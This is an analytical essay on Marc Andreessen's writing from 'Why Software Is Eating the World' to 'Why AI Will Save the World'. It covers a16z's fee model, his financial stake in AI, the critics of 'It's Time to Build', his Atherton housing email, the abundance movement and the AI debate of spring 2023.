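# Andreessen Horowitz's essays on technology and AI, from "It's Time to Build" (2020) to "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023)

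## Who wrote these essays, and what does a venture firm gain by arguing in public?

Marc Andreessen, an American software entrepreneur turned investor, published a series of essays defending technology between April 2020 and June 2023. In *It's Time to Build* (2020) he blamed the West's poor response to the coronavirus pandemic on an unwillingness to build things, from hospital gowns to houses. He posted *Why AI Will Save the World*, which runs to nearly 7,000 words, on the website of his firm, a16z, in June 2023. In it he argues that fear of AI is a moral panic out of proportion to the danger, that AI will make people richer and more capable, and that the West should develop it as hard and as fast as it can.

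Andreessen Horowitz is often shortened to a16z, where 16 is the number of letters between the first and the last. The venture capital firm raises money from large investors and buys stakes in young private companies, hoping that a few of them will grow enormous. Guzman noted in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* (2023) that many of the start-ups Andreessen invested in depended on AI by then. He therefore stood to profit from the technology he was praising.

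### The firm and how it earns its money

Andreessen first became known for leading the team that wrote the web browser Mosaic while he was a student at the University of Illinois in the early 1990s. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2023) describes Mosaic as the first easy-to-use graphical web browser that could run on a wide range of computers. It became the foundation of Netscape, which Andreessen co-founded and later sold. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz, who had run the early cloud computing company Loudcloud, started a16z. The two founders control the firm, which has no board of directors or outside shareholders, Andreessen told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023.

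Andreessen Horowitz has grown very large for a venture capital firm. In January 2026, Sophia and Hu reported for Reuters that it managed over $90 billion and had backed companies including Facebook, Instagram, Coinbase and Lyft. A more recent FINTRX profile, *Andreessen Horowitz*, lists $106 billion under management and 738 employees.

Most of that money belongs to outside investors called limited partners, typically pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, put in $400 million in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *The venture firm that ate Silicon Valley just raised another $15 billion*. Limited partners cannot easily take their money out. Andreessen told Patel that the basic lock-up is about ten years, and that the firm can extend it to fifteen, or to twenty for very good companies.

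For managing the money, the firm takes an annual fee, which is a percentage of the fund, and a share of any profit the fund eventually makes. On the long-customary terms of 2% a year and 20% of the gains, a $1 billion fund brings in up to $200 million in fees over ten years, however the investments turn out (many firms lower the fee in the later years). If the fund's holdings finally sell for $3 billion, the firm also takes $400 million of the $2 billion gain. If they sell for $1 billion, it gets only the fees. Terms differ from fund to fund. When a16z raised $1.5 billion for its fifth fund, for example, it set aside $500 million as an overflow pool for companies that needed much more capital, and Dan Primack (2016) reported that it would collect fees on that pool only once it had committed the money.

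The firm earns more in fees if it raises more, and it raises often. *a16z Raises $1.1 Billion For The Machine Age Fund* (2026), from its law firm Cooley, lists $7.2 billion raised in April 2024, more than $15 billion in January 2026, $2.2 billion for crypto that May and $1.1 billion that August. At the customary 2% management fee, the January money alone would bring in about $300 million a year.

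Investors have to decide on the next fund long before they know how the last one did. In 2016 the first three a16z funds showed gross returns of 2.6, 2.3 and 1.7 times the money invested, but Primack pointed out in *Diving Into the Andreessen Horowitz Disclosure Debate* (2016) that the vast majority of those returns existed only on paper. By October 2025 the firm had paid out over $25 billion since its founding. Renbarger and Newcomer, in *Andreessen Horowitz DPI Numbers Show Pre-2015 Vintages & Crypto Driving Returns* (2025), attribute most of the returns to its older funds and its crypto bets. When TechCrunch asked in January 2026 how much cash investors had received for each dollar paid in, the firm did not respond.

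A venture fund may return little cash for years, so a persuasive account of where technology is heading gives a pension fund a reason to commit money for a decade. It also helps to attract founders, who can often choose between investors. It may influence the laws that govern the companies Andreessen Horowitz funds, and the firm now also spends money on that aim directly, through lobbying and political donations. Fortune (2026) attributes part of the firm's rise to deliberate brand-building, which was new to venture capital in the 2010s and is now standard.

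### Talking one's book

Traders call their holdings their book, and to "talk your book" is to publicly recommend what you already own. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, interviewed Andreessen a few weeks after the 2023 essay came out. At the start of *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Thompson said he mostly avoids interviewing venture capitalists because they find it hard to resist talking their book. He would rather founders did it, since they have no choice. Andreessen joked that Thompson's other guests never did such a thing, then added that his firm is a registered investment adviser and that he avoids naming particular companies where he can. Avoiding names matters less when the subject is AI as a whole, because praise of the field benefits most of the firm's portfolio.

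None of this makes Andreessen insincere. Somebody who believes that AI will remake the economy will naturally buy shares in AI companies, and an outsider cannot tell from the holdings which came first. A gap between what the firm tells the public and what it tells its own people would be better evidence of insincerity. *The Power Brokers*, an admiring profile published on a16z's own news site in January 2026, is the only account that bears on this, and it describes no such gap. It reports that the firm trains its staff on the same claims that it makes in public and has made the same pitch since its first offering document. A friendly profile published by the firm is weak evidence, though it seems plausible that Andreessen believes the pitch.

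Andreessen also holds a theory under which his firm's interests and the public's more or less coincide. It comes from James Burnham, the American political writer who argued in the 1940s that salaried managers were taking over capitalism from its owners. Andreessen told Patel that managers are good at running things at scale but do not build new things, because their first concern is to keep their jobs. Founders do build new things, he argued, and venture capital exists to fund them. Without it, he said, "there will be no innovation forever". Patel objected that venture capitalists have board seats and preferred shares, which give them some control over companies they do not own and make them look rather like Burnham's managers. Andreessen granted that his firm was a hybrid. The theory is convenient for him and much too strong, since public laboratories and large companies have produced plenty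 of new technology, but anyone who holds it will see no conflict between defending his investments and defending progress.

Andreessen's self-interest probably shows in what he leaves out. He told Thompson that people who run or invest in companies must mind the consequences of what they say, and that he waits until his views are also "palatable for the people who rely on me". This is an ordinary constraint in business, and it means a reader can take the essays as honest and still expect gaps in them, particularly about harms to people outside the industry. His interest is a reason to check his claims, but it can't settle whether they are true, so his arguments should be answered on their merits. He accepts this principle in the 2023 essay, where he attacks the motives of people who call for AI regulation but allows that their arguments still need an answer.

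### The pattern set in 2011

Andreessen was most open about his financial stake in the essay that made his name as a writer, *Why Software Is Eating the World* (2011). It appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* when rising prices for private internet companies had people talking about a second dot-com bubble. Andreessen disagreed. In the third paragraph he disclosed that his firm had invested in Facebook, Groupon, Skype, Twitter, Zynga and Foursquare, and that he personally held a stake in LinkedIn. He argued that these were real businesses with high margins, and that people debating their prices were overlooking a larger change, as software companies were about to take over large parts of the economy.

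He attributed the timing to wider internet access and cheaper computing. Over two billion people had broadband, up from perhaps 50 million a decade earlier, and he expected at least five billion to own smartphones within ten years. The cost of running a basic internet application had fallen from about $150,000 a month in 2000 to about $1,500 on Amazon's cloud. A small company could therefore reach the whole world without building anything physical first.

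Most of the essay goes through industries one by one. The bookseller Borders handed its online sales to Amazon in 2001 because it thought them unimportant, and was going bankrupt by the time Andreessen wrote. Netflix had done similar damage to Blockbuster, and photo-sharing sites had replaced Kodak. He extended the argument to cars, retail logistics, oil exploration and defence, and named health care and education as next in line, adding that his firm was backing start-ups in both. The essay's last line is "I know where I'm putting my money." He conceded that in industries with a large physical component, such as oil and gas, software would mainly help the established companies. He also wrote that many workers would be stranded and might never work in their fields again, and the only remedy he offered them was education.

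Looking back in 2023, Thompson agreed with Andreessen that there had been no bubble in 2011, but he doubted the example of Amazon, which he thought had become a logistics company whose real protection was billions of dollars' worth of warehouses and vehicles. Andreessen replied that car makers had told him the same about Tesla, and that investors now valued Tesla above the rest of the world's car industry combined, though he admitted that the rest of the industry still sold far more cars. He still held that the best software company wins in the long run, which is hard to test without a time frame. One of his more specific predictions came out badly. In 2011 he described Microsoft as increasingly threatened with irrelevance, but his 2023 essay named Microsoft's Bing as an example of advanced AI that anyone could use for free. The Bing chatbot ran on a model from OpenAI, a much younger company,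 so a newcomer did supply the invention, but Microsoft brought it to the public.

The later essays follow much the same pattern. Andreessen starts from a public mood he thinks mistaken or feeble, goes through one field after another, sets new companies against old ones and ends with a call to action. "It's Time to Build" covers housing, education, manufacturing and transport, and calls on readers to build. "Why AI Will Save the World" goes through the supposed dangers of AI and ends with a promise that he and his firm will back as many AI engineers as they can.

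### Why Andreessen says he writes

Andreessen traces his motives to how outsiders have criticized the technology industry. He told Thompson that for the first fifteen or twenty years of his career, they dismissed what he and his colleagues made as trivial. They described social media as an app for telling people what your cat had for breakfast. He recalled a well-known commentator who said, after Facebook turned down a billion dollars from Yahoo, that Mark Zuckerberg should have taken the money and run as fast as his flip-flops would carry him. Over about a decade, he said, the complaint reversed, and critics came to see technology as "pure evil". Andreessen thinks neither charge was right, though he does not call the criticism wholly unfair. He argues that because technology turned out to matter a great deal and the subject is complicated, the industry has "a responsibility to explain ourselves".

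Thompson offered a reason why the people who defend technology tend to have money at stake. Anyone who understands technology well enough to defend it can earn far more working in it than writing about it. If he is right, nearly every capable defender of the industry stands to profit from the argument, and readers who dismiss interested parties will hear few capable defenses.

"It's Time to Build" responded to New York City's appeal in April 2020 for rain ponchos that hospital staff could wear as gowns. "Why AI Will Save the World" came in 2023, after what Marc Andreessen called a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington and Brussels. He said he would have let people keep their opinions, but demands for new laws had reached a point where he could not let the matter pass. Those laws would have applied to companies he had a stake in, so the duty to explain coincided with the firm's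 interests.

Andreessen Horowitz displays *Why AI Will Save the World* on its AI page beside *The Little Tech Agenda*, a statement that bad government policy is now the greatest threat to start-ups. A standard notice under the firm's posts, including the 2020 essay, attributes the opinions to the individual author and not the firm, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 essay's closing reference to "my firm and I". A writer in Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the industry, described the 2023 essay as part of a long-standing strategy of using misleading visions of the future to create hype and extract profits. The profit motive is clear enough, but a critic has to show claim by claim that the visions are misleading.

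### Terms and texts

A few terms recur in the essays and in the replies to them. An incumbent is an established company that new competitors threaten, as Amazon threatened Borders. Regulatory capture occurs when rules, or the body that makes them, are bent to serve the regulated companies, for example through a licence with conditions that only a rich company can meet. Andreessen complains about it in both 2020 and 2023. In these debates, people usually use "open-source AI" loosely to mean models whose trained parameters (the numbers a model learns from its data) anyone may download and run. Start-ups can build on such models without a larger company's permission, and nobody can recall the models after release.

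Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans or permanently ends humanity's control over its future. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their makers or users intend. In the 2023 essay, Andreessen associates "alignment" with people who want to keep AI from producing hate speech and misinformation, and "safety" with people who fear extinction. But researchers who fear extinction commonly call their own work alignment. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022. Its followers want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible.

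These are the main texts, up to the last before the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023:

- 20 August 2011: *Why Software Is Eating the World*, in the *Wall Street Journal*.
- 18 April 2020: *It's Time to Build*, on the a16z website. Rao, in *How, What, and Where to Build*, called it Andreessen's first serious public writing in nearly a decade; Rao had himself worked with the firm on the ideas of the 2011 essay.
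- 2021: *Technology Saves the World*, in *Future*, a publication that the firm had set up itself. Andreessen congratulated the industry on its part in the pandemic, in a passage that Stratechery quoted with some scepticism.
- 6 June 2023: *Why AI Will Save the World*, on the a16z website.
- 16 June 2023: a podcast in which Andreessen discusses that essay with one of his partners at the firm, Andreessen and Casado's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023).
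- June 2023: the long interview with Thompson, in which he defends the essay against questions from a host who mostly agreed with him.

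## What did "It's Time to Build" argue, and how did its critics answer?

When Andreessen wrote "It's Time to Build" in April 2020, hospitals across the West were running out of basic equipment. He refused to blame any one party or government, because no Western country, state or city had been ready for the pandemic. He blamed part of the failure on poor foresight and the rest on a "widespread inability to build".

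Andreessen began with what America lacked at the time, which included coronavirus tests and the cotton swabs for them, ventilators, intensive-care beds, masks and medical gowns, for which New York wanted to substitute ponchos. He expected trouble with vaccines as well, because factories might not be able to make enough doses and an Ebola vaccine had taken five years to get through testing and approval after the 2014 outbreak. He was too pessimistic about the timing, as regulators authorised the first coronavirus vaccines before the end of 2020. He also complained that the federal government collects money from every citizen and business each year but had no quick way to send relief to tens of millions of laid-off workers. He accepted that vaccines are hard, but wrote that masks and payments are not, and that Americans lacked them because they had chosen not to build the factories and systems.

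He said the same of most of American life. San Francisco and cities like it had built so little new housing that ordinary people could not afford to move there for work, and the makers of the television series *Westworld* went to Singapore to film a city of the future. The best universities taught a tiny fraction of the four million Americans who turn 18 each year. Companies had moved manufacturing abroad for cheap labour when they could have built automated factories at home. Supersonic aircraft, delivery drones and high-speed trains had not appeared. Andreessen mistakenly dated the last big innovation in schooling, the Montessori method, to the 1960s. Maria Montessori opened her first school in Rome in 1907, which if anything helps his argument.

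The essay's examples rest on the claim that mass-produced goods, such as computers and televisions, quickly get cheaper, while housing, schooling and hospital care get more expensive. Andreessen concluded that only building could put a home and a family within every American's reach. Most economists hold a similar view about housing, but the argument is weaker for schools and hospitals. The economist William Baumol argued in the 1960s that services which depend on people's time get more expensive as wages rise elsewhere, because a teacher can't teach many more children in an hour than teachers could a century ago. More school buildings would not solve this problem, and Andreessen's own proposal to match every child with an older tutor online would need more labour.

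Andreessen blamed inertia, regulatory capture, and a lack of desire and will. By inertia he meant that people wanted to prevent things more than they wanted to have them. He ruled out a lack of money, because the federal government had paid for long wars and repeated bailouts and had just passed a $2 trillion rescue package in two weeks. He also ruled out capitalism, because all these fields were already lucrative, and a lack of technical skill, because the country was full of skyscrapers and smartphones.

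Of the causes Andreessen names, only regulatory capture is specific enough for a reader to look for evidence of it. Desire and will are almost the same thing, and both come close to restating the problem. He also rules out other causes too quickly, at least for the mask shortage that prompted the essay. *It's time to build - if you have the bucks* (Boykis, 2020) points out that mask factories had moved overseas about twenty years earlier. A domestic factory kept for the next pandemic loses money in every ordinary year, so a profit-seeking company will not keep one unless somebody pays it to. Andreessen's account fits San Francisco housing far better, because developers there want to build and the rules stop them.

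Andreessen made separate demands of the right and the left because he did not want the argument to belong to one party. He thought the right started closer to his position, since it generally favours production, but that it too often protected favoured companies. It should fight crony capitalism, regulatory capture and risky offshoring, stop preferring share buybacks to new products, and back new industries and new science without apology. He told the left, which trusts the public sector more, to prove that the public sector works better. It could start with the hospitals for military veterans, and it could demand that Harvard, which takes public money, teach 100,000 or even a million students a year. To deal with climate change, it could build ten nuclear reactors, then a hundred, then the few thousand that he said would replace all fossil-fuel power stations. He ended by urging everyone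 to ask each other what they were building, and critics who disliked his list to write their own.

Many readers liked the essay immediately. The economics blog Marginal Revolution highly recommended it, and the conservative National Review's *Yes, America Should Build More* called it "really appealing". The critics mostly accepted that the shortages were real but disagreed with Andreessen about the causes, and some thought he was partly responsible.

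### Too little desire or too many vetoes?

Ezra Klein replied in Vox within a week that Andreessen was wrong about why America fails to build. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Ezra Klein On Vetocracy*, Klein, who had covered Congress for almost twenty years, described a capital full of plans for universal pre-school, clean energy, cheaper housing and prizes for new drugs. Politicians wanted these things, but the plans did not pass. He argued that American institutions had become what the political scientist Francis Fukuyama calls vetocracies, in which too many people can stop a thing from happening. He saw this in federal, state and local government and in private companies.

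Klein also made a partisan point, which the blogger John Gruber (2020) quoted: government in a vetocracy will work poorly if one of the two parties wants it to. In response to Andreessen's challenge to say what to build, Klein proposed institutions that lean towards action. He would start by ending the filibuster, the Senate rule that lets a minority block most bills.

A rousing essay might help if Americans have lost the wish to build, but if they want to build and other people can stop them, enthusiasm won't be enough without different rules. The evidence favours Klein, and Andreessen seems to have come to agree with him. Bloomberg's *Marc Andreessen Laments American 'Vetocracy'* (2022) reported that at a conference in Washington in May 2022 he blamed a "vetocracy", which he described as a set of systems in which many people can say no. His examples were San Francisco's housing and California's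 high-speed railway, which he said would already be running if this were China. He still thought that a cultural and political change lay behind the vetoes, so he had not entirely given up the idea that desire mattered.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepted most of Klein's description but doubted that anyone could act on it. Klein traces many of the vetoes to citizens' reasonable demand for ways to stop planners such as Robert Moses, who ran much of New York's public building in the mid-twentieth century and bulldozed neighbourhoods without consulting residents. Alexander suspected that vetoes accumulate and are never removed, because reporters interview the victims when a leader does harm, but usually nobody notices when a leader fails to do something useful. A politician who removed a veto would be blamed for the next disaster, get little credit for the next bridge, and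 might let the old abuses return. The same doubt applies to Andreessen's essay, because he lists what Americans failed to build without discussing the purpose of the rules that stopped them.

### What the critics asked of Silicon Valley

Ben Thompson agreed with the essay's sentiment and applied its demands to the technology industry. In Stratechery's *How Tech Can Build* (2020), he asked why so much of America's innovation had come from software. One possible explanation was that software was simply the future, which he guessed Andreessen had believed for most of his career. Another was that software was the one field where regulators and incumbents had not got in the way. Thompson gave the second explanation considerable weight, and he thought the industry had taken the easier path by staying in software.

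Software also suits venture capital unusually well because it costs a lot to write but almost nothing to copy, so one success can pay for many failures. The things Andreessen was now calling for cost a substantial amount for every unit, and would mostly be built outside Silicon Valley.

Thompson asked for three changes. Technology companies should let people work from anywhere, which would spread founders around the country and give firms leverage over overbearing regulators, since they could leave. Investors should back companies that combine software with factories, vehicles or defence systems, and stop insisting on gross margins of 90%. Most of all, he wanted a new kind of fund for businesses that are more likely to succeed but less likely to become enormous, which he thought Andreessen was best placed to create. a16z has since partly met the second request through its American Dynamism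 practice, which invests in defence, manufacturing and similar fields, but it has not clearly met the third.

Boykis, a data scientist, had read the essay in lockdown with two small children at home, and she wanted to know what building could mean for somebody like her. Thousands of people were sewing masks, but hospitals needed more than home sewing could ever supply, and even state governments were losing orders to federal buyers. Her example of somebody who managed to build was Larry Ellison, the billionaire co-founder of the database company Oracle, who spoke to President Trump and within a week had engineers working on a national database of coronavirus treatments. Boykis also held venture capital partly responsible for the situation. Instacart, a grocery delivery company that a16z had backed, had still not got safety supplies or hazard pay to its drivers.

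She concluded that the country had built too much, and that its systems had grown so large that only the very big and very well-connected could get anything through them. She therefore wanted some people to chip away at these systems while others built. One billionaire's database is weak evidence for her conclusion, and Andreessen would also gladly remove much of what she objects to, such as legal hurdles and ineffective government. Her stronger point is that Andreessen asked all his readers what they were building, when almost nobody is in a position to build a mask factory.

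The New Republic, a left-wing magazine, went further in 2020 and read the essay as a tacit admission that Silicon Valley and venture capital now produce little of value. Andreessen made no such admission, though he did say that the country should demand more of its investors, but only at the end of a list that began with politicians.

### The Atherton email

Andreessen lives in Atherton, a Silicon Valley town of fewer than 7,500 people and the most expensive postcode in the United States. California makes its towns plan for new housing every eight years, and it required Atherton to plan for 348 homes. The town had never had multi-family housing, but its draft plan would have allowed some on a few sites. In June 2022, a month after Andreessen's speech about vetoes, he and his wife, Laura Arrillaga-Andreessen, emailed the mayor and council under the subject line "IMMENSELY AGAINST multifamily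 development!" They wanted the town to drop all the sites, saying the new homes would "MASSIVELY decrease our home values" and bring noise and traffic.

Jerusalem Demsas revealed the email that August in an Atlantic article, which the economics site Econlib quotes at length. The town's plan was modest. Mibach (2022), in *Tech titan wants more housing, just not in his neighborhood*, counted 137 townhouses on nine properties, and Lodewick (2022), in *The Silicon Valley royalty that populates America's richest town*, counted only 58 homes. The town had already removed the sites from its plan when Demsas's article came out.

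Virginia Postrel (2022), in *Marc Andreessen's Housing NIMBYism Is Losing Ground*, noted that the email was in the first person singular and did not sound like Andreessen, and suggested that his wife had written it. Both of them signed it, though, according to Fortune (2022), and he did not respond to reporters. According to Reason's *Marc Andreessen's High-Tech Fix for the Housing Crisis*, the vast majority of neighbours who sent in comments also objected. The Andreessens opposed multi-family zoning anywhere in the town, which was a broader objection than some others made. The basketball player Stephen Curry, for example, opposed a single site near his home, as Fortune (2023) reported.

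Andreessen's apparent hypocrisy doesn't refute his argument, because if more homes would lower prices around San Francisco, they would do so whatever he wants for his own street. The writer at Econlib, who thought the 2020 essay excellent, applied its argument to Atherton, saying that people gain more from new housing in richer areas, so Atherton is not the wrong place for it. The email also supports part of the essay's diagnosis. Andreessen had written that people must want new things more than they want to prevent them, and two years later he apparently favoured housing in general but wanted even more to prevent it nearby.

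The episode counts against the idea that urging people to build will get things built. Andreessen, one of the country's best-known advocates of building, did not act on his own essay when the value of his house was at stake. The town listened to its current residents, and the people who would have moved into the townhouses had no vote. Resnikoff, in *On Atherton's Property Values*, called the town's problem structural and much deeper than the actions of any one homeowner, which is roughly Klein's view applied to a single suburb. The episode also shows that Andreessen defined incumbents too narrowly. In 2020 he had banks, airlines and carmakers in mind, but in Atherton the incumbents were homeowners, including him.

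Demsas and Postrel both looked to the state government for a remedy. California can now fine a town up to $600,000 a month for failing to produce an acceptable plan, and Postrel thought the threat let councillors loosen their rules and blame the state. She doubted that the state would accept Atherton's revised plan, and it rejected two versions before certifying a third in May 2025, The Almanac reported. The main hurdle was the lack of multi-family housing open to the general public, according to the Town of Atherton's *Multi-Family Housing*. In October 2024 the town had allowed such housing on eight private lots with room for 84 homes in total. A newer state law, in force from July 2026, bars the town from setting height limits below 75 feet on seven properties near public transport.

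This does not guarantee that anyone will build. Developers could have bypassed much of Atherton's zoning while its housing plan did not comply with state law, but none applied to do so. Still, state pressure has changed what owners there may build, a change the residents would not have made on their own.

### Second thoughts about masks and gowns

Andreessen has since changed his mind about the equipment that prompted the essay. When Thompson asked him in a June 2023 Stratechery interview what he would write differently, he said that the gowns and masks had probably done nothing, because the virus travels through the air. He said hospitals can contain an airborne virus only in a negative pressure room, which draws air in so that it does not leak into the rest of the building. He partly excused himself because people in April 2020 still feared catching the virus by touch, but he also blamed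 himself a little because he had once sat on a hospital board and seen how hospitals deal with airborne infections.

This correction goes too far. He told Thompson that airborne viruses generally get through even an N95, the close-fitting mask that hospital staff wear. But an N95 must filter at least 95% of very fine airborne particles in testing, and hospitals relied on such masks against tuberculosis, which also spreads through the air, long before 2020. His point that N95s need careful fitting, which few civilians know how to do, is stronger. Researchers still disagree about how much masks helped when the general public wore them, often badly, but that is a separate question from whether they could protect hospital staff.

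Even if he were right, the essay's complaint about shortages would still hold. Its 2020 list already included negative pressure rooms, so on his new view America still lacked what it needed most. The problem is with treating building as an end in itself, which Thompson had praised the essay for doing in 2020. If the gowns were useless, a country determined to build gown factories would have built the wrong thing. Somebody still has to find out what is worth building, and the essay offers no method for that beyond inviting critics to send in their own lists. Andreessen did not draw this lesson in the interview. He came away unsure whom he could trust to tell the truth, and he saw the same hysteria in the alarm about AI.

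### From the essay to "abundance"

The essay's clearest political descendant is on the centre-left, in Klein's work. Klein introduced the term "supply-side progressivism" in a New York Times column of September 2021, which he and the journalist Derek Thompson discuss in Thompson (2025), *Plain English with Derek Thompson*. He called for a liberalism that builds in a later column, which Outside the Beltway's *Why America Can't Build* discusses. Derek Thompson wrote about an "abundance agenda" in The Atlantic in 2022, and he told Publishers Weekly that he had been thinking mainly about medical supplies, housing and energy. The two published their book *Abundance* in March 2025. In *Abundance and the Left*, an interview by Sunkara (2025) for the socialist magazine Jacobin, Klein said the book's thesis was that much of what is wrong with American society comes from "manufactured scarcities".

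It is hard to say how much credit Andreessen deserves for this. Klein's 2020 reply to him already contained one of the book's main ideas, that American institutions are biased against action, so the essay at least gave Klein an occasion to set it out. But the shortages of 2020 were widely noticed, and some of the people involved had started much earlier. In a conversation published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Steven Teles and a colleague recalled a series of cross-party dinners for journalists, academics and policy specialists that began in 2008.

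Teles (2025), in *Varieties of Abundance*, identifies two goals that the abundance movement's factions share. They want to help newcomers against incumbents who bend the rules, among whom he includes homeowners who block new housing and doctors who use licensing to keep out competition. They also want a government that can do complicated things competently, which means freeing officials from many of the procedures that bind them. Andreessen made the case for newcomers in 2020. On government, he mostly challenged the left to show that the public sector could build, without saying what stood in its way. Teles also argues that abundance is compatible with almost any ideology, from a socialism in which the state does the building to a right-wing politics that supports profit-seeking developers. Andreessen assumed much the same when he made separate demands of the two parties.

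By January 2026 Brink Lindsey, also of the Niskanen Center, could point to a bestselling book, an annual conference with 15 organisations on its host committee, a bipartisan Build America Caucus in Congress, and a "progress" movement on the right that identifies many of the same problems. *Two Cheers for Abundance* (2026), from the centre-right think tank AEI, found much to like, particularly for technology policy, but warned against accepting the prescriptions uncritically. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, a hostile account from the left, says the movement has hundreds of millions of dollars behind it and has done well at winning over the elite, including mayors and governors who cite the book by name. Andreessen used his slogan again in his 2023 essay on AI.

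## How did the argument move from the pandemic to artificial intelligence?

In "Technology Saves the World" (June 2021), Andreessen wrote that the technology industry had answered his call to build and that he was proud of it. He credited the industry with delivering vaccines to the public within a year, and with the video appointments, remote work, online shops and online lessons that got people through the lockdowns.

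Almost nothing on this list was a response to the 2020 essay. Thompson, who quoted the new essay at length in Stratechery, pointed out that a cynic could say the pieces had all existed before the pandemic. On that reading, Andreessen was telling the industry to carry on as before, which would suit a venture capital firm that already knew how to fund software. Andreessen was also generous about the results. The American government ordered hundreds of millions of vaccine doses before anyone knew whether they would work, and its scientists helped design Moderna's. He thought schools had worked out online learning, but by 2022 American pupils' maths scores had fallen further than at any time since the national tests began in 1990.

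Remote work excited Andreessen most. He called it "a permanent civilizational shift" and perhaps the most important thing to have happened in his lifetime. He argued that big cities could be badly governed and still keep their residents because people had always had to live near their work. If good jobs could go anywhere, people could leave. In 2020 he had wanted skyscrapers in San Francisco, but remote work now gave him an answer to the housing shortage that didn't require the city to build anything.

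Thompson found this persuasive. He thought local democracy would always favour existing residents, so competition between places was a better hope than orders from above, and the answer might be small towns and suburbs. But suburban residents can also oppose new housing, as the Andreessens did in an email to Atherton a year later. Americans still worked from home on roughly a quarter of their paid working days in 2023, but the country is still short of homes.

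The essay made far less of a stir than "It's Time to Build". Even for Andreessen, Thompson joked, bad news is popular news.

### Future, crypto and American Dynamism

"Technology Saves the World" appeared in Future, an online publication that a16z launched that month with more than 30 pieces and a promise of monthly editions. MediaPost's *Andreessen Horowitz's 'Future' Site Won't Threaten Tech Publishers* (2021) traces the site to the firm's blog posts about its own investments, which had gradually broadened to cover technology in general. Margit Wennmachers, the partner behind Future, told Bloomberg that she had a business goal. A venture firm has to see the deals, pick the right ones and win them, and she expected a reputation for believing in technology to attract founders.

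Wennmachers described Future's outlook as "rational optimism", and wrote that it is better to live after the industrial revolution than in a farming society. Vice, which reported that Future had launched with a defence of financial speculation, called this a false binary. The objection is fair, because few of the firm's critics wanted to return to subsistence farming. They were arguing about which new products did more good than harm. Andreessen used the same contrast in 2023, writing that without intelligence people would still be living in mud huts. The firm closed Future in late 2022, after about eighteen months, and went back to publishing on its own website.

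The firm also promoted crypto in these years, and in May 2022 it raised $4.5 billion for its fourth crypto fund. Crypto systems let strangers keep a shared record, such as one of payments, without a central authority that they all trust. In Noahpinion's *Marc Andreessen, VC and tech pioneer*, an interview by the economics blogger Noah Smith in the summer of 2021, Andreessen said it would take 30 years to work through everything this made possible. He also partly agreed, two years before "Why AI Will Save the World", with the investor Peter Thiel's remark that AI is a left-wing idea, because central machines make the decisions, while crypto is a right-wing one.

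Crypto prices crashed in 2022, and the exchange FTX collapsed that November. In a 2023 Stratechery interview, Thompson asked Andreessen whether crypto had been a mistake, and whether he now wanted back some of the reputation it had lost him, to help him make his argument about AI. Andreessen denied that there was a trade-off. He said the firm had influence because it always sided with people building new things, whatever the mood. He granted that some crypto investors had been "left holding the bag", but said a16z had kept the vast majority of everything it ever bought. He disapproved of investors who announce that a wave is over while they still own companies in it. Continued support is a sensible thing to promise founders, but it makes his public enthusiasm less informative, since he would express it in any market.

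The firm's American Dynamism practice was its closest response to the 2020 essay. Katherine Boyle, a partner at the firm, set out the idea in January 2022, presenting start-ups as the way out of national stagnation. By 2024, American Dynamism posts on the a16z site also covered AI, and one called it uniquely suited to the problems of America's industrial base.

### Who was in the way?

In April 2020 Andreessen refused to blame a party or a government, because he thought everything had failed. By the summer of 2021 he was telling Smith that the pandemic had shown the failure of virtually all public bodies around the world and the remarkable success of private companies, above all American technology companies. He said that both political parties were "savaging" the industry and that "our public sector hates our private sector and wants to destroy it". As the vaccine orders show, this contrast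 between public failure and private success was too simple.

Andreessen had also stopped worrying that the industry built too little in the physical world. He told Smith that software was "a lever on the real world" because writing code could create a new transport system such as Lyft. His advice was to "lean as hard into software as we possibly can". He used nearly the same words about AI in "Why AI Will Save the World".

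Most of his case for AI was also in place by then. He told Smith that AI was "just software, math, numbers", that the machines were not becoming self-aware, and that he preferred the name "augmented intelligence". He expected it to bring growth, new jobs and higher wages. He and his colleagues also already had an explanation for why people worry about new technology. An item in Future described the hand-wringing as a predictable four-step cycle driven by politicians, scientists and the media. In November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, Andreessen and Smith (2022), in *Why Technology Still Matters with Marc Andreessen*, discussed three stages in how people react to new technologies and how the process often ends in regulation. (This Smith is Steph Smith, who hosted the firm's podcast.) The alarm of 2023 therefore explains the timing of his writing about AI better than its content.

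"Why AI Will Save the World" identified Andreessen's opponents much more clearly than "It's Time to Build" had. They were researchers who feared extinction, activists who wanted to police what AI may say, and companies that wanted protection from competitors. He had already complained about regulatory capture in 2020, but he had mostly treated the failure to build as something Americans shared. He had asked the left to prove him wrong and his critics to send in their own lists of what to build. In 2023 he told readers who favoured restrictions on what AI may say that most people in the world did not want them to win.

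### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. In early March 2023, Andreessen was still responding to an older fear, arguing in a post that AI would not cause unemployment, but the debate changed quickly after that.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a halt if the laboratories would not agree to one. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible. No major laboratory stopped. A week later the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that a six-month pause was far too short, and that governments should be willing to bomb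 data centres that broke a ban. On 31 March Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on privacy grounds, then let it return about four weeks later.

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May. Hinton had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the technique behind these models. He said he had left to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

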